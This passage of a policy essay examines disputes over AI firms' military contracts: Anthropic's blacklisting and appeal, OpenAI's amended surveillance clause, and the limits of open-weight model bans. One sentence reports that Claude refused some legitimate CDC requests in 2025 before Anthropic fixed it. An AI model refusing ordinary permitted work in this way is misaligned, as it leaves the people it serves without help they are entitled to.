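The Washington case concerned a different law. The appeals judges ruled two to one that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for the president. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar decisions before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November.

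Anthropic's refusal has cost it business and left its legal position uncertain. According to news reports that Lin cited, however, the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency that intercepts communications, began deploying a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, in April. Anthropic had announced the model for defensive cybersecurity.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The government argued that elected leaders should set limits on the military. Hegseth demanded access for "every LAWFUL purpose" and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the armed forces operate. Blanche, speaking for the administration, wrote that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans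 is already illegal and that the department had no interest in it.

There are good reasons for this view. Congress and the courts decide what surveillance the law allows, and voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's managers. Hoepman made a similar complaint when Apple and Google dictated terms to health ministries during the pandemic. Having to ask a company for permission would also be impractical during an urgent operation, yet Emil Michael, a defence official, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department could call them in real time to request an exception. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude also refused some requests from the US public health agency, the CDC, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

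But American agencies can still lawfully buy people's location records without a warrant. An analyst can study only a few of those records in a day, whereas a model could go through millions and summarize each person's habits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point in an email to the department, writing that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

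A supplier that refuses a contract term also isn't giving orders to the army, because the department could buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The argument about elected authority is a good reason for the department to choose a different supplier, but a much weaker reason for forbidding every military contractor to do business with the old one.

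Company policy is still not a satisfactory substitute for law. Anthropic's managers chose which two limits to keep and could drop them next year, as they had already dropped the others. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, the ban would bind every supplier and agency.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI (2026) said it had ruled out mass domestic surveillance and that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. In published answers to questions about the deal, OpenAI said it had also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

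Critics thought the contract still left room for domestic surveillance, and within days the two sides agreed to change it. AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) quotes the new wording, which says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals". A 2 March update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that this covers surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

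The clause on bought data is valuable because it addresses the largest gap in American law. But the word "intentionally" weakens the promise. If an analyst uses the model to search foreign messages for a suspect, and it also summarises the messages of 500 Americans who wrote to people abroad, the department could say it had not intended to watch them. The sentence also begins by referring to "applicable laws", so a change in the law, or in how government lawyers read it, might change what the promise means.

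Outsiders can't settle this from the parts OpenAI has published. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's muddled statements that week raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

OpenAI has one practical advantage over Anthropic. It says it will supply its models only through the cloud and keep its own "safety stack" running, so it may be able to block some uses instead of relying on the customer's word. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed these arrangements as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its checks for anyone to test the accusation.

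The department replaced Anthropic within a day, so the refusal can't have delayed any surveillance by much. But it may have improved OpenAI's terms, because the dispute had drawn public attention to domestic surveillance, and OpenAI went back to negotiate the new clause only after the criticism.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, meaning they keep the trained network to themselves or supply it only to chosen customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers.

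| | Closed model on the developer's servers | Closed model on the customer's systems | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ChatGPT | Claude at the Defense Department | Meta's Llama |
| Can the developer see how people use it? | usually | no | no |
| Can the developer cut off a user? | yes | only from later versions | no |
| What a ban on surveillance relies on | monitoring and account bans | the contract | the licence |

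In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta said that its terms forbade this, but it had no way to take the model back.

The social media tool that OpenAI exposed in February 2025 is another likely example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the tool's makers appear to have used, or tried to use, a model from a second American laboratory as well as OpenAI's. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's investigators believed the tool itself ran on Llama. If so, banning the ChatGPT accounts deprived the makers of help with copywriting and debugging, but the tool could keep running. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse the company's models may use different models at different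 stages of their work.

The effect of a closed supplier's ban therefore depends partly on how difficult the task is. A security agency can sort posts by topic or translate intercepted calls with a free model that nobody can withdraw, but it may need the best model available to find the owner of a carefully disguised account.

Open-weight models also have a privacy advantage. A clinic that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its patients' records to an AI company, which might keep them or receive a court order to hand them over.
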